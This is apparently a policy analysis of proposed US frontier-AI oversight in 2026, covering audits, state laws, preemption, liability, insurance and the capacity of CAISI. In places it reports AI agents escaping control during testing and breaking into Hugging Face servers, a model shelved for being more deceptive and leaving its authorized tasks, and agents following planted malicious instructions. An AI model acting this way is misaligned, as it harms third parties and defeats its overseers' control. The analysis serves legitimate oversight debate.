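| June 1 | The organization sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time |
| June 15 | The developer tells the organization what it has done, or plans to do, about the recommendations |
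| June 22 | The organization gives the developer a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate |
| July 1 | The developer sends the Under Secretary the main findings and the opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report |
| December 1 | The next report is due |

Sending the report to the developer and officials at the same time makes it harder for the developer to negotiate the findings before officials see them, though the bill does not prohibit the organization from showing the developer a draft first.

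The bill requires the organization to keep monitoring between reports, since six months is a long time in this field. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents started a new message board on a Wednesday and were running code on Hugging Face's servers by Saturday. If the organization decided an earlier favorable finding was no longer valid, it would have seven days to send a supplemental report. The developer would then have seven days to answer, and the organization another seven to give its opinion. The government would have both documents within 21 days after the developer received the report. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a critical safety incident.

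If the organization determined that inadequate safeguards posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then consider an emergency order. The Secretary would have a source of technical advice other than the developer, which the FAA lacked when it relied on Boeing to explain the 737 MAX.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

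The verification organization would judge each developer by whether it had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". In the bill, this means safeguards good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. In its simplest form, a model passes if

B > p × H

where B is the model's expected benefit in a year, p is the chance that it contributes to a catastrophe that year, and H is the cost of the catastrophe.

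Suppose a model is worth $20 billion a year to the people who use it, and a catastrophe would cost $50 billion. The model would pass as long as the chance of catastrophe was below 40% a year, a limit hardly anyone would call safe. If the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the limit would fall to 2%, but current risk estimates are not precise enough to show whether a model meets it.

The benefits are hard to measure too, partly because the bill does not specify whose benefits count or what to compare them with. If customers could switch to a rival model that was almost as good, the benefit of having this one might be only $1 billion a year. For the $50 billion catastrophe, the highest acceptable risk would then be 2% instead of 40%. A developer would prefer the larger estimate of benefits, and the bill gives the auditor no rule for rejecting it.

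The test could also excuse a developer that left out a cheap safeguard. If the $50 billion catastrophe had a 2% chance of occurring each year, the expected harm would be $1 billion a year, and a model worth $20 billion would pass. A $10 million safeguard that halved the risk would prevent $500 million a year in expected harm, but the developer could pass the test without it. American negligence law has a better rule for this case. Judge Learned Hand wrote in a 1947 decision about a runaway barge that a precaution is required when it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. Congress could add that rule to the bill's definition.

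Audits should count benefits as well as risks, because no model is perfectly safe and an auditor who looked only at risk could find fault with every useful one. In practice, verification organizations would probably rely on simpler questions, such as whether a model has a dangerous ability and how often experts can get past its safeguards. The Under Secretary could standardize those questions when setting the minimum requirements for assessments.

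### When a developer ignores its auditor

The July text sets penalties for a very large developer that fails to hire a verification organization, denies it access, or does not respond to its report. It sets no penalty for a developer that responds on time but changes nothing.

Suppose a verification organization recommended giving every test agent separate credentials, so that one agent could not take over a server that others used. The developer might refuse because the change would slow its research. The organization would write an opinion that this response was inadequate, and the developer would have to send the opinion to the Under Secretary. But officials could not order the change unless the Commerce Secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk. The public might not learn of the disagreement, because the developer would have to publish a redacted version of the original report but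 not the later opinion.

Bullock found the same weakness in the June draft. He thought officials might be able to fix it by regulation but warned that courts have become skeptical of agencies that read their powers broadly. The July text tells the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", but the phrase appears in a list of rules for verification organizations, so a court could easily decide that it applies only to them and not to developers.

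The November revision closes the gap with corrective orders, which would be binding instructions to fix a problem. These orders would suit problems that are too serious to leave to the developer but do not justify suspending a model. In the example above, officials could require separate credentials while the research continued. The revision would also have the government assign evaluators, so a developer could not choose a lenient one.

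Officials could abuse this power too. An administration that disliked a model's political answers might call them a deficiency and order the company to correct them. To prevent this, the law should limit corrective orders to catastrophic risks identified in an assessment and let developers appeal the orders in court. Supporters and critics should both check how the revision's final wording handles appeals.

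Even a clear power to order repairs may not be enough. Federal bank supervisors can require a bank to correct unsafe practices, but they did not do enough to make Silicon Valley Bank quickly fix the serious problems they had identified before it failed in March 2023. Barr (2023) reported in the *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. A law on corrective orders should therefore require a deadline for each repair and a penalty that grows if the developer misses it.

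### The Senate's duty of care

Senate negotiators considered a broader obligation in September 2026, before their talks stalled. Stan, relying on Reuters, reported that their draft would create a duty of care requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators had not published the draft.

A duty of care does not depend on what a company promised in its framework. A developer that never thought to write a rule about agents sharing a server could still breach that duty if a careful competitor would have prevented the sharing. The duty can also become stricter as safety methods improve, without a new regulation each time.

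The drawback is that a company would not know exactly what the duty required until a regulator or court decided, perhaps after a disaster. The phrase "with the goal of" also weakens the duty, because a developer could sincerely aim to prevent catastrophes and still take inadequate precautions. A duty to take reasonable precautions would be stronger.

The negotiators also disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Amy Klobuchar, the leading Democrat in the talks, said any agreement must require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. A duty of care would work better with such testing, because without it, officials might not learn that a company had been careless until after the harm occurred. Published frameworks and regular assessments would also help companies by giving them some evidence of what counts as reasonable care.

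### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The choice of auditor may matter as much as the audit's rules. The best evidence comes from Gujarat, a state in western India that requires many polluting factories to have a private environmental audit every year. Under the usual system, each factory chose and paid its auditor, who reported the factory's pollution to the state regulator. The state certified the auditors and could remove dishonest ones.

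Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment with the regulator. They took 473 factories and randomly chose about half of them for the new system, in which:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor a fixed fee.
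- Independent teams went back to some factories to repeat the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The usual system was largely corrupt. Its auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, when the true share was 59%. A suspicious number of their readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Firms that audited factories in both groups reported more honestly under the new system, so the selection of more honest auditors could not fully explain the improvement.

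The factories under the new system also cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group. This modest average improvement came mostly from the worst polluters, which risked the most once the regulator had accurate readings because it reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

The experiment changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked all at once, so it cannot show how much each change contributed. But it is unusually strong evidence that auditors who depend on their clients can mislead a regulator on a large scale, even when the regulator has certified them.

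### Who should choose and pay AI auditors

Under the July FRONTIER Act, a very large developer would choose and pay its own verification organization, much as factories did under Gujarat's old system. The bill has stricter licensing rules than Gujarat did and requires the Under Secretary to write rules on conflicts of interest. But an organization with five possible clients could lose a fifth of its market by upsetting one. Bullock expects auditors paid by developers under Illinois's law to compete by causing developers the least trouble, and the evidence from Gujarat supports that prediction.

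Several people in the auditing business have made related complaints. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. The writer, a professional auditor, would benefit from such rules, but the Gujarat auditors faced the same pressure. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) says the July bill lacks truly independent verification and records made at the time of events. Both complaints are fair. The bill requires developers and verification organizations to keep assessment reports and supporting material for five years, but an auditor also needs original logs that neither the developer's staff nor its agents can alter.

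Having the government assign evaluators, as in the November revision, would copy one part of the Gujarat reform. Congress could also copy the payment rule by collecting a fee from each developer and paying evaluators a fixed rate from the resulting fund. The July text already includes a version of the reform's repeated measurements, since it would let the Under Secretary order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. That check would be more convincing if a different organization did the new assessment.

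The comparison is limited because an engineer can measure the smoke from a chimney again and get a similar number, while two honest experts may disagree about whether a model's safeguards are adequate. Random checks would be better at catching an auditor who invented a test result than one who always gave the developer the benefit of the doubt. Assigning a new evaluator every year would expose a developer's secrets to more people and waste time, because each evaluator would need months to learn the developer's systems. Assignments of about three years might be a reasonable compromise.

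Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle for the biggest companies. Forty full-time assessors at $500,000 each would cost $20 million a year. A company at the very large threshold spends an average of $3.3 billion a year on AI development, so the assessors would add about 0.6% to its spending. Its own engineers would also have to spend time helping them. OpenAI seems willing to accept these costs. In September 2026, one of its top executives endorsed the bill's requirement for outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

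### What developers already do voluntarily

OpenAI has also shown that a developer's own standards can stop a release. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks.

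This is a success for voluntary safeguards, because the company gave up a planned product without a government order. But it is a single decision by a company that had just had an embarrassing incident. OpenAI wrote the standards, ran the tests and interpreted the results, and it could have released the model anyway without breaking a federal licensing law. A developer with weaker standards or less money might have released it.

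Both leading American laboratories have since invited outsiders in for longer periods. In October, Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, the nonprofit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. The company compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

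OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) explains that each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. These restrictions are understandable, since a report might describe a security hole the company has not yet fixed. But a delay could also keep a warning from customers until after a release.

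The bank comparison leaves out an important difference, which is that bank examiners work for the government and a bank cannot dismiss them. Similarly, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at each operating nuclear plant and normally moves them after seven years so that they do not become too close to the people they inspect. The SAFE AI Act draft would come nearer to this model by placing government evaluators inside AI companies.

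The July FRONTIER Act would leave evaluation to private organizations but give officials more of the findings. A developer could redact the public version of an assessment, but it would have to describe what it had removed and why, and officials could see the original. The verification organization would also have to disclose any material limit on its access. The advantage of the voluntary arrangements is that they already exist, whereas the first assessments under the bill would probably be at least two years away.

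### The December 31 deadline

The White House is trying to extend outside auditing to more companies without a statute. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of control described in the White House Accord: internal controls on models, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The controls are supposed to address cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks and stop models from hacking other systems.

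The accord set no dates, so the SI Force agreed on some with the signatories in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX committed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. They also promised to have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and would aim to have the board committee meet by then.

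These commitments remain voluntary. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Mascellino's paraphrase) and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord allows that Congress might eventually turn its measures into law.

A company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract, because the auditor has no deadline for finishing its work. Anthropic and OpenAI could perhaps meet it with the evaluators they already have, so it may matter more for the other four companies. The SI Force could not fine a company that missed the deadline. The FTC might sue a company that falsely told the public it had hired an auditor, but it would have a much harder time suing a company that really had hired one, even a bad one.

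## State law and lawsuits as substitutes for a federal regulator

The companies face no penalty for breaking their December promises, but three states have already made similar promises legally binding. In California, a large frontier developer that ignores its own published safety framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If state laws and lawsuits make developers careful enough, Congress may not need to create a federal regulator.

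### What the three state laws require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the other two states borrowed heavily from it. It applies to developers whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. All of them must report critical safety incidents and publish a transparency report on each new model. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report certain dangers.

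Bullock describes the three states' transparency rules as substantially identical. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, lets the state's Department of Financial Services write more detailed rules. Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits. According to FPF, both states also require large developers to keep a current ownership filing.

The state attorney general enforces each of the three laws by asking a court for civil penalties. Victims of an AI incident can't sue for damages under any of them, and no state official can use them to suspend a model.

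Little enforcement has been visible. In February, Fortune (2026) reported a watchdog group's claim that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI replied that it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. State officials would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no penalty under SB 53 had become public by early December.

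The dispute shows how hard it is to enforce a promise that the company wrote itself. A regulator with rulemaking power could set the meaning of such wording for every developer, while California's attorney general would have to persuade a judge in each case.

### Whether state laws are enough

One argument for relying on the states is that California alone can reach most of the leading American developers, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. A framework that a developer publishes to comply with California law is also available to readers elsewhere. State attorneys general do not answer to the president, which matters to people who fear that a federal regulator would favor the president's allies.

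States have also acted while Congress has not. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and a former Democratic congressman, told Roll Call that state lawmakers had been "a backstop for tech accountability" for two decades. State lawmakers can also amend their laws quickly. If California's definition of an incident did not cover the July break-in, the legislature can change it next year.

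Bullock supports the state laws but thinks they are no substitute for a federal system. Illinois has given no agency explicit power to write audit rules, so its auditors will have to rely on phrases such as "generally accepted auditing standards", although the field has few such standards. New York gave that power to a financial regulator, which may face practical and constitutional obstacles in supervising software companies on the other side of the country. xAI's thin safety framework apparently satisfies California's requirements. The federal government also has far more technical staff and experience than any state.

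State law falls short most on national security. California's emergency office could not have handled the cryptographic weaknesses disclosed in December, which required secret checks and classified warnings. A state also cannot run classified tests of a model's ability to help with weapons, or control who uses the model abroad.

State laws are a reasonable way to make companies publish their plans, but a weak way to judge those plans or handle an emergency. To stop a dangerous model, a state's lawyers would have to go to court under some other law.

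### Three versions of preemption

Congress can write a federal rule as a ceiling, which stops states from demanding more, or as a floor, which lets them demand more but not less. Disagreement over this choice has delayed federal AI legislation since July 2025, when the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

The 2026 proposals differ widely in what they would leave to the states.

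| | Great American AI Act draft, June | FRONTIER Act, July | FRONTIER Act, November revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| State rules displaced | Those "specifically regulating" the development of any AI model | New obligations on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting about catastrophic risk | None that are stronger than the federal rules |
| Duration | Three years | No end date | Not applicable |
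| SB 53's main duties | Displaced | Depends on the meaning of "new" | Remain where stricter |
| California's law on disclosing training data | Displaced | Probably remains | Remains |

The June draft was the broadest of the three. Its sponsors exempted laws on how people use AI after release, but many state laws on use also affect how models are built. Suppose a state required chatbots to refuse sexual conversations with children, and a company could comply only by retraining its model. Bullock expects courts to look at what such a law does in practice. In 2012, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk, because the ban effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law already did.

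The FRONTIER Act of July is much narrower. It would leave states free to protect children, enforce general laws against fraud, and decide which AI systems their own agencies buy. State whistleblower protections would probably survive too, because the bill does not list them among the subjects it preempts.

Under the bill, no state may "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on developers in the listed subjects, but the bill does not define "new". If the word means obligations created after the bill passes, SB 53 remains in force. If it means obligations beyond those in federal law, much of SB 53 could be preempted.

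On the second reading, there would also be a gap in time, because the bill would displace state rules as soon as it became law but give large developers a year to publish their federal safety frameworks. During that year, a company might have no enforceable duty to follow any framework. Congress could fix this by keeping each state rule in force until its federal replacement begins.

The third problem is that the bill's federal duties apply only to models above the computing threshold, while its limits on the states cover developers of AI models of any size. A state could not require incident reports from a company whose model fell just below 10²⁶ operations, even though the federal government would not require them either.

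The November revision, the SAFE AI Act draft and the MONITOR Act would all set minimum requirements that states could exceed. If federal law required a report within 72 hours, a state could still demand one within 48. This protects the states' ability to respond to new dangers, but someone would have to decide which rule is stronger. California's 15-day deadline is weaker than a 72-hour one, but a state law with a slower deadline but a broader definition of an incident would be harder to rank.

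### The patchwork argument

Companies say separate state laws would subject them to a confusing patchwork of rules. The sponsors of the July bill gave the same reason for uniform standards, according to Ripon Advance. For frontier safety, the patchwork is small so far, since three states have passed similar laws that affect a handful of rich companies. SB 53 also lets California accept an incident report made under an equivalent or stricter federal rule, so a developer would not have to file twice.

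A better argument for federal control is that a developer usually trains one model for the whole country. If California required a change in training, Texans would get the changed model without having voted for anyone who wrote the rule. Biometric Update reported that the White House has made a version of this argument to Congress, calling AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security.

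That argument supports a federal rule, but not blocking the states before a good one exists. Carson complained that the June draft would turn the existing floor into a "federal ceiling", and Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to preemption in the July bill as well. Preemption also has opponents on the right, including Rep. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, who called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner.

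Bullock would accept letting federal rules on audits, transparency and incident reports replace state rules on those subjects alone. He worries most that federal law would block laws states have not yet written. Models may be much more dangerous in 2028, and a Congress that took years to pass one law may not pass a second in time. A federal floor, which lets states set stricter rules, is the safer choice until the new federal office has shown that it can do the job. If, to get enough votes, Congress has to accept a ceiling, which bars stricter state rules, the ceiling should cover only subjects on which federal duties are already in force, and it should expire.

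### The December 2025 executive order

President Trump tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. His executive order of December 11, 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It told the Commerce Department to list laws it considered onerous and to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. It also asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the Federal Trade Commission to look for ways to override state rules.

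An executive order cannot override a state law; only Congress, a court, or an agency using power that Congress gave it can. The order suggested that some state laws unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce, but the Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld California's rules on pork from pigs raised in other states.

The FCC's authority is also doubtful, because Congress created the agency to regulate communications, not AI development. A week after the order, California joined 23 attorneys general in opposing an FCC inquiry into preemption (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025). The threat of lawsuits and lost money may still discourage some states from passing new laws, but SB 53 was still law a year later, and Illinois had passed its own law.

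### When lawsuits work better than regulation

Lawsuits are another alternative to a federal regulator. Under liability law, a company decides which precautions to take and pays if it causes harm, rather than following rules a regulator set in advance. A company that expects to pay for every injury has a reason to prevent injuries, including those from dangers no official has thought of.

The economist Steven Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four conditions that determine which approach works better:

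- **Knowledge.** Liability works better if companies understand the risks and the cost of reducing them better than officials do.
- **Ability to pay.** Regulation works better if the harm could exceed what the company owns, because a bankrupt company cannot pay the rest.
- **Chance of a lawsuit.** Regulation works better if victims may never find out who harmed them, cannot prove it, or suffer losses too small to sue over.
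- **Administrative cost.** Liability is often cheaper, because courts act only after harm occurs, while a regulator has to supervise everyone all the time.

Developers know their own frontier models far better than officials do, which favors liability over regulation. The advantage is smaller than in most industries, though, because developers can also misunderstand their models, as OpenAI did in July when it misread why its own agents acted as they did. Liability's cost advantage is also smaller than usual, since a regulator would have only a few companies to supervise.

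The other two conditions favor regulation when the harm is large. Hugging Face learned whose agents had attacked it only because OpenAI worked it out and said so. A hospital hit by a similar attack might never learn whom to sue. If a terrorist used a model's advice to make a pathogen, the developer would argue that the terrorist caused the deaths, and investigators might find no record of the conversation.

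Liability looks much better suited to smaller harms. Someone who received dangerous medical advice from a chatbot usually knows which company ran it and may have saved the conversation, and the developer can afford to pay damages. A regulator would struggle to write a rule for every possible bad answer.

Several states are already testing whether lawsuits can address harms from AI. On June 1, 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT, alleging negligence, strict liability, deceptive practices and other claims. The complaint seeks damages and up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). By November, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over its chatbot. These cases fit Shavell's conditions for relying on liability better than a mass-casualty attack would.

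### A company that cannot pay for the harm

Suppose a developer could cause $500 billion in harm but could pay at most $100 billion. If that harm occurred, the developer would lose everything it had, and other people would bear the remaining $400 billion. The threat of a lawsuit would therefore make the developer take only a fifth of the loss into account.

Now suppose a better testing environment would cost $1.5 billion a year and cut the annual chance of this disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The environment would be worth buying, because it would prevent an average of

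0.005 × $500 billion = $2.5 billion

in harm each year. But if the company has to pay for any harm it causes, careful or not, the environment would reduce its expected payments by only

0.005 × $100 billion = $0.5 billion

A company guided only by that saving would not spend the $1.5 billion.

Negligence law would help a little. A company that takes reasonable care owes nothing under negligence law, so buying the environment would eliminate its 1% annual chance of losing $100 billion. That would save the company an average of $1 billion a year, which is still less than the environment costs. If victims had only an even chance of proving their case, both savings would fall by half.

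The example assumes that executives think only about legal costs, but they may also care about their reputations, the victims or their own chance of going to prison. On the other hand, some developers that look rich enough to pay more than $100 billion could not do so after a catastrophe, because much of their value depends on investors' expectations of future profits, which would probably collapse.

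*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024), proposes that if a minor incident showed that a developer had risked a catastrophe, a court could add punitive damages for the catastrophe that might have followed. The company would then pay for the risk before a catastrophe could leave it unable to pay.

If there were 100 small incidents for every $500 billion disaster, courts would have to award $4 billion in extra damages for each incident to cover the missing $400 billion. If an incident did $10 million in actual damage, the extra award would be 400 times the loss. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the actual damages would be constitutional, so a judge would almost certainly reduce the award. Judges and juries would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that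 never happened.

Shavell concluded that society should often use both safety rules and liability. A safety rule would make the developer in the example buy the better testing environment, and liability would give it a reason to fix dangers the rule doesn't cover. He also warned against treating compliance with regulations as a complete defense in court, since a company would then have no reason to do more than the rules require.

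### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he filed the case in San Francisco Superior Court against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company's nonprofit and business arms. Bonta alleges that they tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety.

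The two main claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, rest on general law. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A public nuisance is an interference with rights a community shares, such as a factory's pollution of a river. Bonta argues that OpenAI's experiments put the public at risk in a comparable way. The California Attorney General's Office announced the suit in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), which said the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from those experiments. This is essentially Shavell's concern about companies that do not pay for the risks they create.

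Bonta wants a judge to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the violations. He also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 escapes as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, or about two hours' revenue for a company at the FRONTIER Act's "very large" threshold. A court could count many more violations if it found that OpenAI had deceived large numbers of customers. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation.

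OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit singled out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. He pointed to OpenAI's published reports and stronger safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). By early December the case was less than three weeks old, so it was too soon to know whether the nuisance theory would succeed.

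The complaint says that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is accurate, the state's investigation has already revealed more about the scale of the problem than OpenAI's voluntary reports had. The information was not easy to get, however. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of stonewalling.

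The case also shows that general state law can cover internal use, since a company can be liable for harm an unreleased model does to others. The July FRONTIER Act would leave such general laws in place. But if a judge ordered OpenAI to publicly report every future escape, the company could argue that the order was a new reporting duty aimed at an AI developer, and that federal law displaced it.

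### What a judge could do in an emergency

A lawsuit for damages cannot help during an emergency. OpenAI announced its role in the break-in on July 21. Bonta's office served a subpoena 71 days after the announcement and sued after 118 days. A final judgment may take years. California counties sued paint companies in 2000, also claiming a public nuisance, over lead paint, and did not settle until 2019, for $305 million.

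A judge can act much sooner by issuing a temporary restraining order, which keeps things as they are until both sides can argue their case. In urgent cases, this can happen within a day or even hours. An order against a company based in San Francisco could cover what it does with its models anywhere, and an executive who ignored it could go to jail for contempt.

But a court can act only after someone with a legal right to sue learns of the danger, identifies the developer, gathers evidence and files a case. When OpenAI resumed its testing on July 7, no outsider knew enough to ask a court to stop it.

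The judge would also have to make a technical decision with little help. Each side would bring its own experts, and the developer would know far more than anyone else in court. Judges are rightly reluctant to shut down a product that millions of people use after hearing only a few hours of evidence. A federal office that already received incident reports and tested the model could make a better decision faster, which courts could then review.

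### Insurance and nuclear accidents

Insurance could solve part of the problem of developers that cannot pay for the harm they cause. If developers had to carry $500 billion of coverage, victims would be compensated even if the developer went bankrupt. Insurers would charge careless companies more, and might inspect them before agreeing to cover them. American insurers began inspecting steam boilers in the 1860s, long before most states regulated them.

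Nobody sells close to that much cover for AI. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources said the figure was much lower. $300 million would pay for 0.06% of a $500 billion disaster. In November the newspaper reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from some business policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

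Businesses can insure against smaller AI losses. Some insurers at Lloyd's of London, for example, cover costly mistakes by a business's chatbot. Insurers can price these policies because the losses are limited and mostly independent of one another. But a flaw in a frontier model could hurt thousands of customers on the same day, and insurers have no past catastrophes to use in calculating a premium.

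Nuclear power had the same difficulty in the 1950s, when private insurers would cover only a fraction of the possible damage from a reactor accident. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which still governs compensation. The system now works in three steps:

1. The owner of each large reactor site buys about $500 million of private insurance.
2. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the country's large reactors share the next part of the bill, up to about $166 million per reactor. This brings the total to roughly $16 billion.
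3. Above that amount, the industry owes nothing more, and Congress has to decide how to compensate the remaining victims.

After a serious release of radiation, victims do not have to prove negligence, and one federal court hears all the cases. In return, the industry's liability is capped. That cap could be far too low for a major disaster. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that compensation, cleanup and decommissioning after the Fukushima accident would cost nearly $200 billion.

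A similar pool for AI would have very few members. If six developers each promised up to $20 billion after a catastrophe, the pool would provide at most $120 billion, less than a quarter of the harm in the earlier example. It would still give each developer a financial reason to care about its competitors' safety. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear operators set up an organization to inspect one another's plants, partly because they knew one company's accident could hurt them all. AI developers might do the same, though antitrust law would limit how closely they could work together.

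The pool would also need a regulator. Congress never treated nuclear insurance as a replacement for licensing and inspection. After the accident at Three Mile Island, insurers began paying living expenses to evacuated families within days and eventually spent about $71 million on claims and legal costs. But they had no power to make other companies shut down reactors with similar equipment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had that power, and that spring it kept several of those reactors offline until their owners had made safety changes.

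## The agency: skill, independence and abuse of power

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could judge when those reactors were safe to restart because it had its own engineers and a legal right to inspect the plants. CAISI, the federal office that tests frontier models, has no such right, and its staff budget is very small. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

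### What CAISI has now

CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and took the name CAISI in 2025. By October 2026 the administration had renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but CAISI is still the more familiar name.

Published figures for CAISI's budget differ because of a loan. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the center's fiscal 2026 funding at about $15 million, which includes part of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund. IFP estimates that the center would need $26 million a year just to run basic evaluations and write baseline standards. If each employee costs $250,000 in pay, benefits and overhead, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

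Developers give CAISI access to their models voluntarily, under agreements that began with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. CAISI cannot require access to a model that a company wants to withhold, such as the research model behind most of the July break-in.

The center published useful tests until it stopped releasing them. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on the most secure model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. The Associated Press dates Congress's questions about the halt in publication to August 2026, but Senator Budd's office (2026) had already raised reports, in a letter of June 26, that the center had been ordered to stop releasing its findings.

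The center has also had trouble keeping leaders. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute has filled in since. The July post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* also mentions the departure of Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher.

Control of the center has been moving toward the White House. In about April, Commerce Secretary Lutnick invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to help manage it. In October the administration planned to have three of the center's senior officials report to the two men, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relied on The Information. A White House official attributed the change to coordination problems with Commerce. The change could bring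 the center more influence and perhaps more money, but critics of the move fear that officials will alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry.

### The other candidates

Congress could give the job to an existing agency or create a new one. The table compares the main choices.

| Candidate | Staff and money | Access to models and secrets | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $10 million a year plus a loan | Voluntary agreements with developers; some classified testing with other agencies | Useful tests, but no recent published ones and no permanent director |
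| New Commerce office | None yet | A legal right to companies' reports, under the July FRONTIER Act | None |
| CISA, in Homeland Security | Roughly $3 billion a year; about a third fewer staff than in January 2025 | Classified intelligence on cyber threats; no right to examine models | Long experience of cyber incidents, little of biological risk |
| NSA | Exact figures secret; tens of thousands of staff | Extensive secrets; a central role in the June order's voluntary reviews | Leading cryptographers, but a confusing public warning in December |
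| Energy Department | Roughly $50 billion a year for all its work; 17 national laboratories | Nuclear weapons secrets, its own supercomputers and some voluntary access to models | Helped Anthropic build a filter for questions about nuclear weapons |
| New independent agency | None yet | Whatever Congress grants | None |

The NSA is probably the best of these at judging how well a model can hack, but it also hacks foreign computers. For years it kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret in order to exploit it. Someone stole the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw and published it in April 2017, and the next month other hackers used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across Britain. If a frontier model found a similar flaw, the NSA would have a reason to keep it secret, so the agency should advise the regulator on cyberattacks rather than be the regulator itself.

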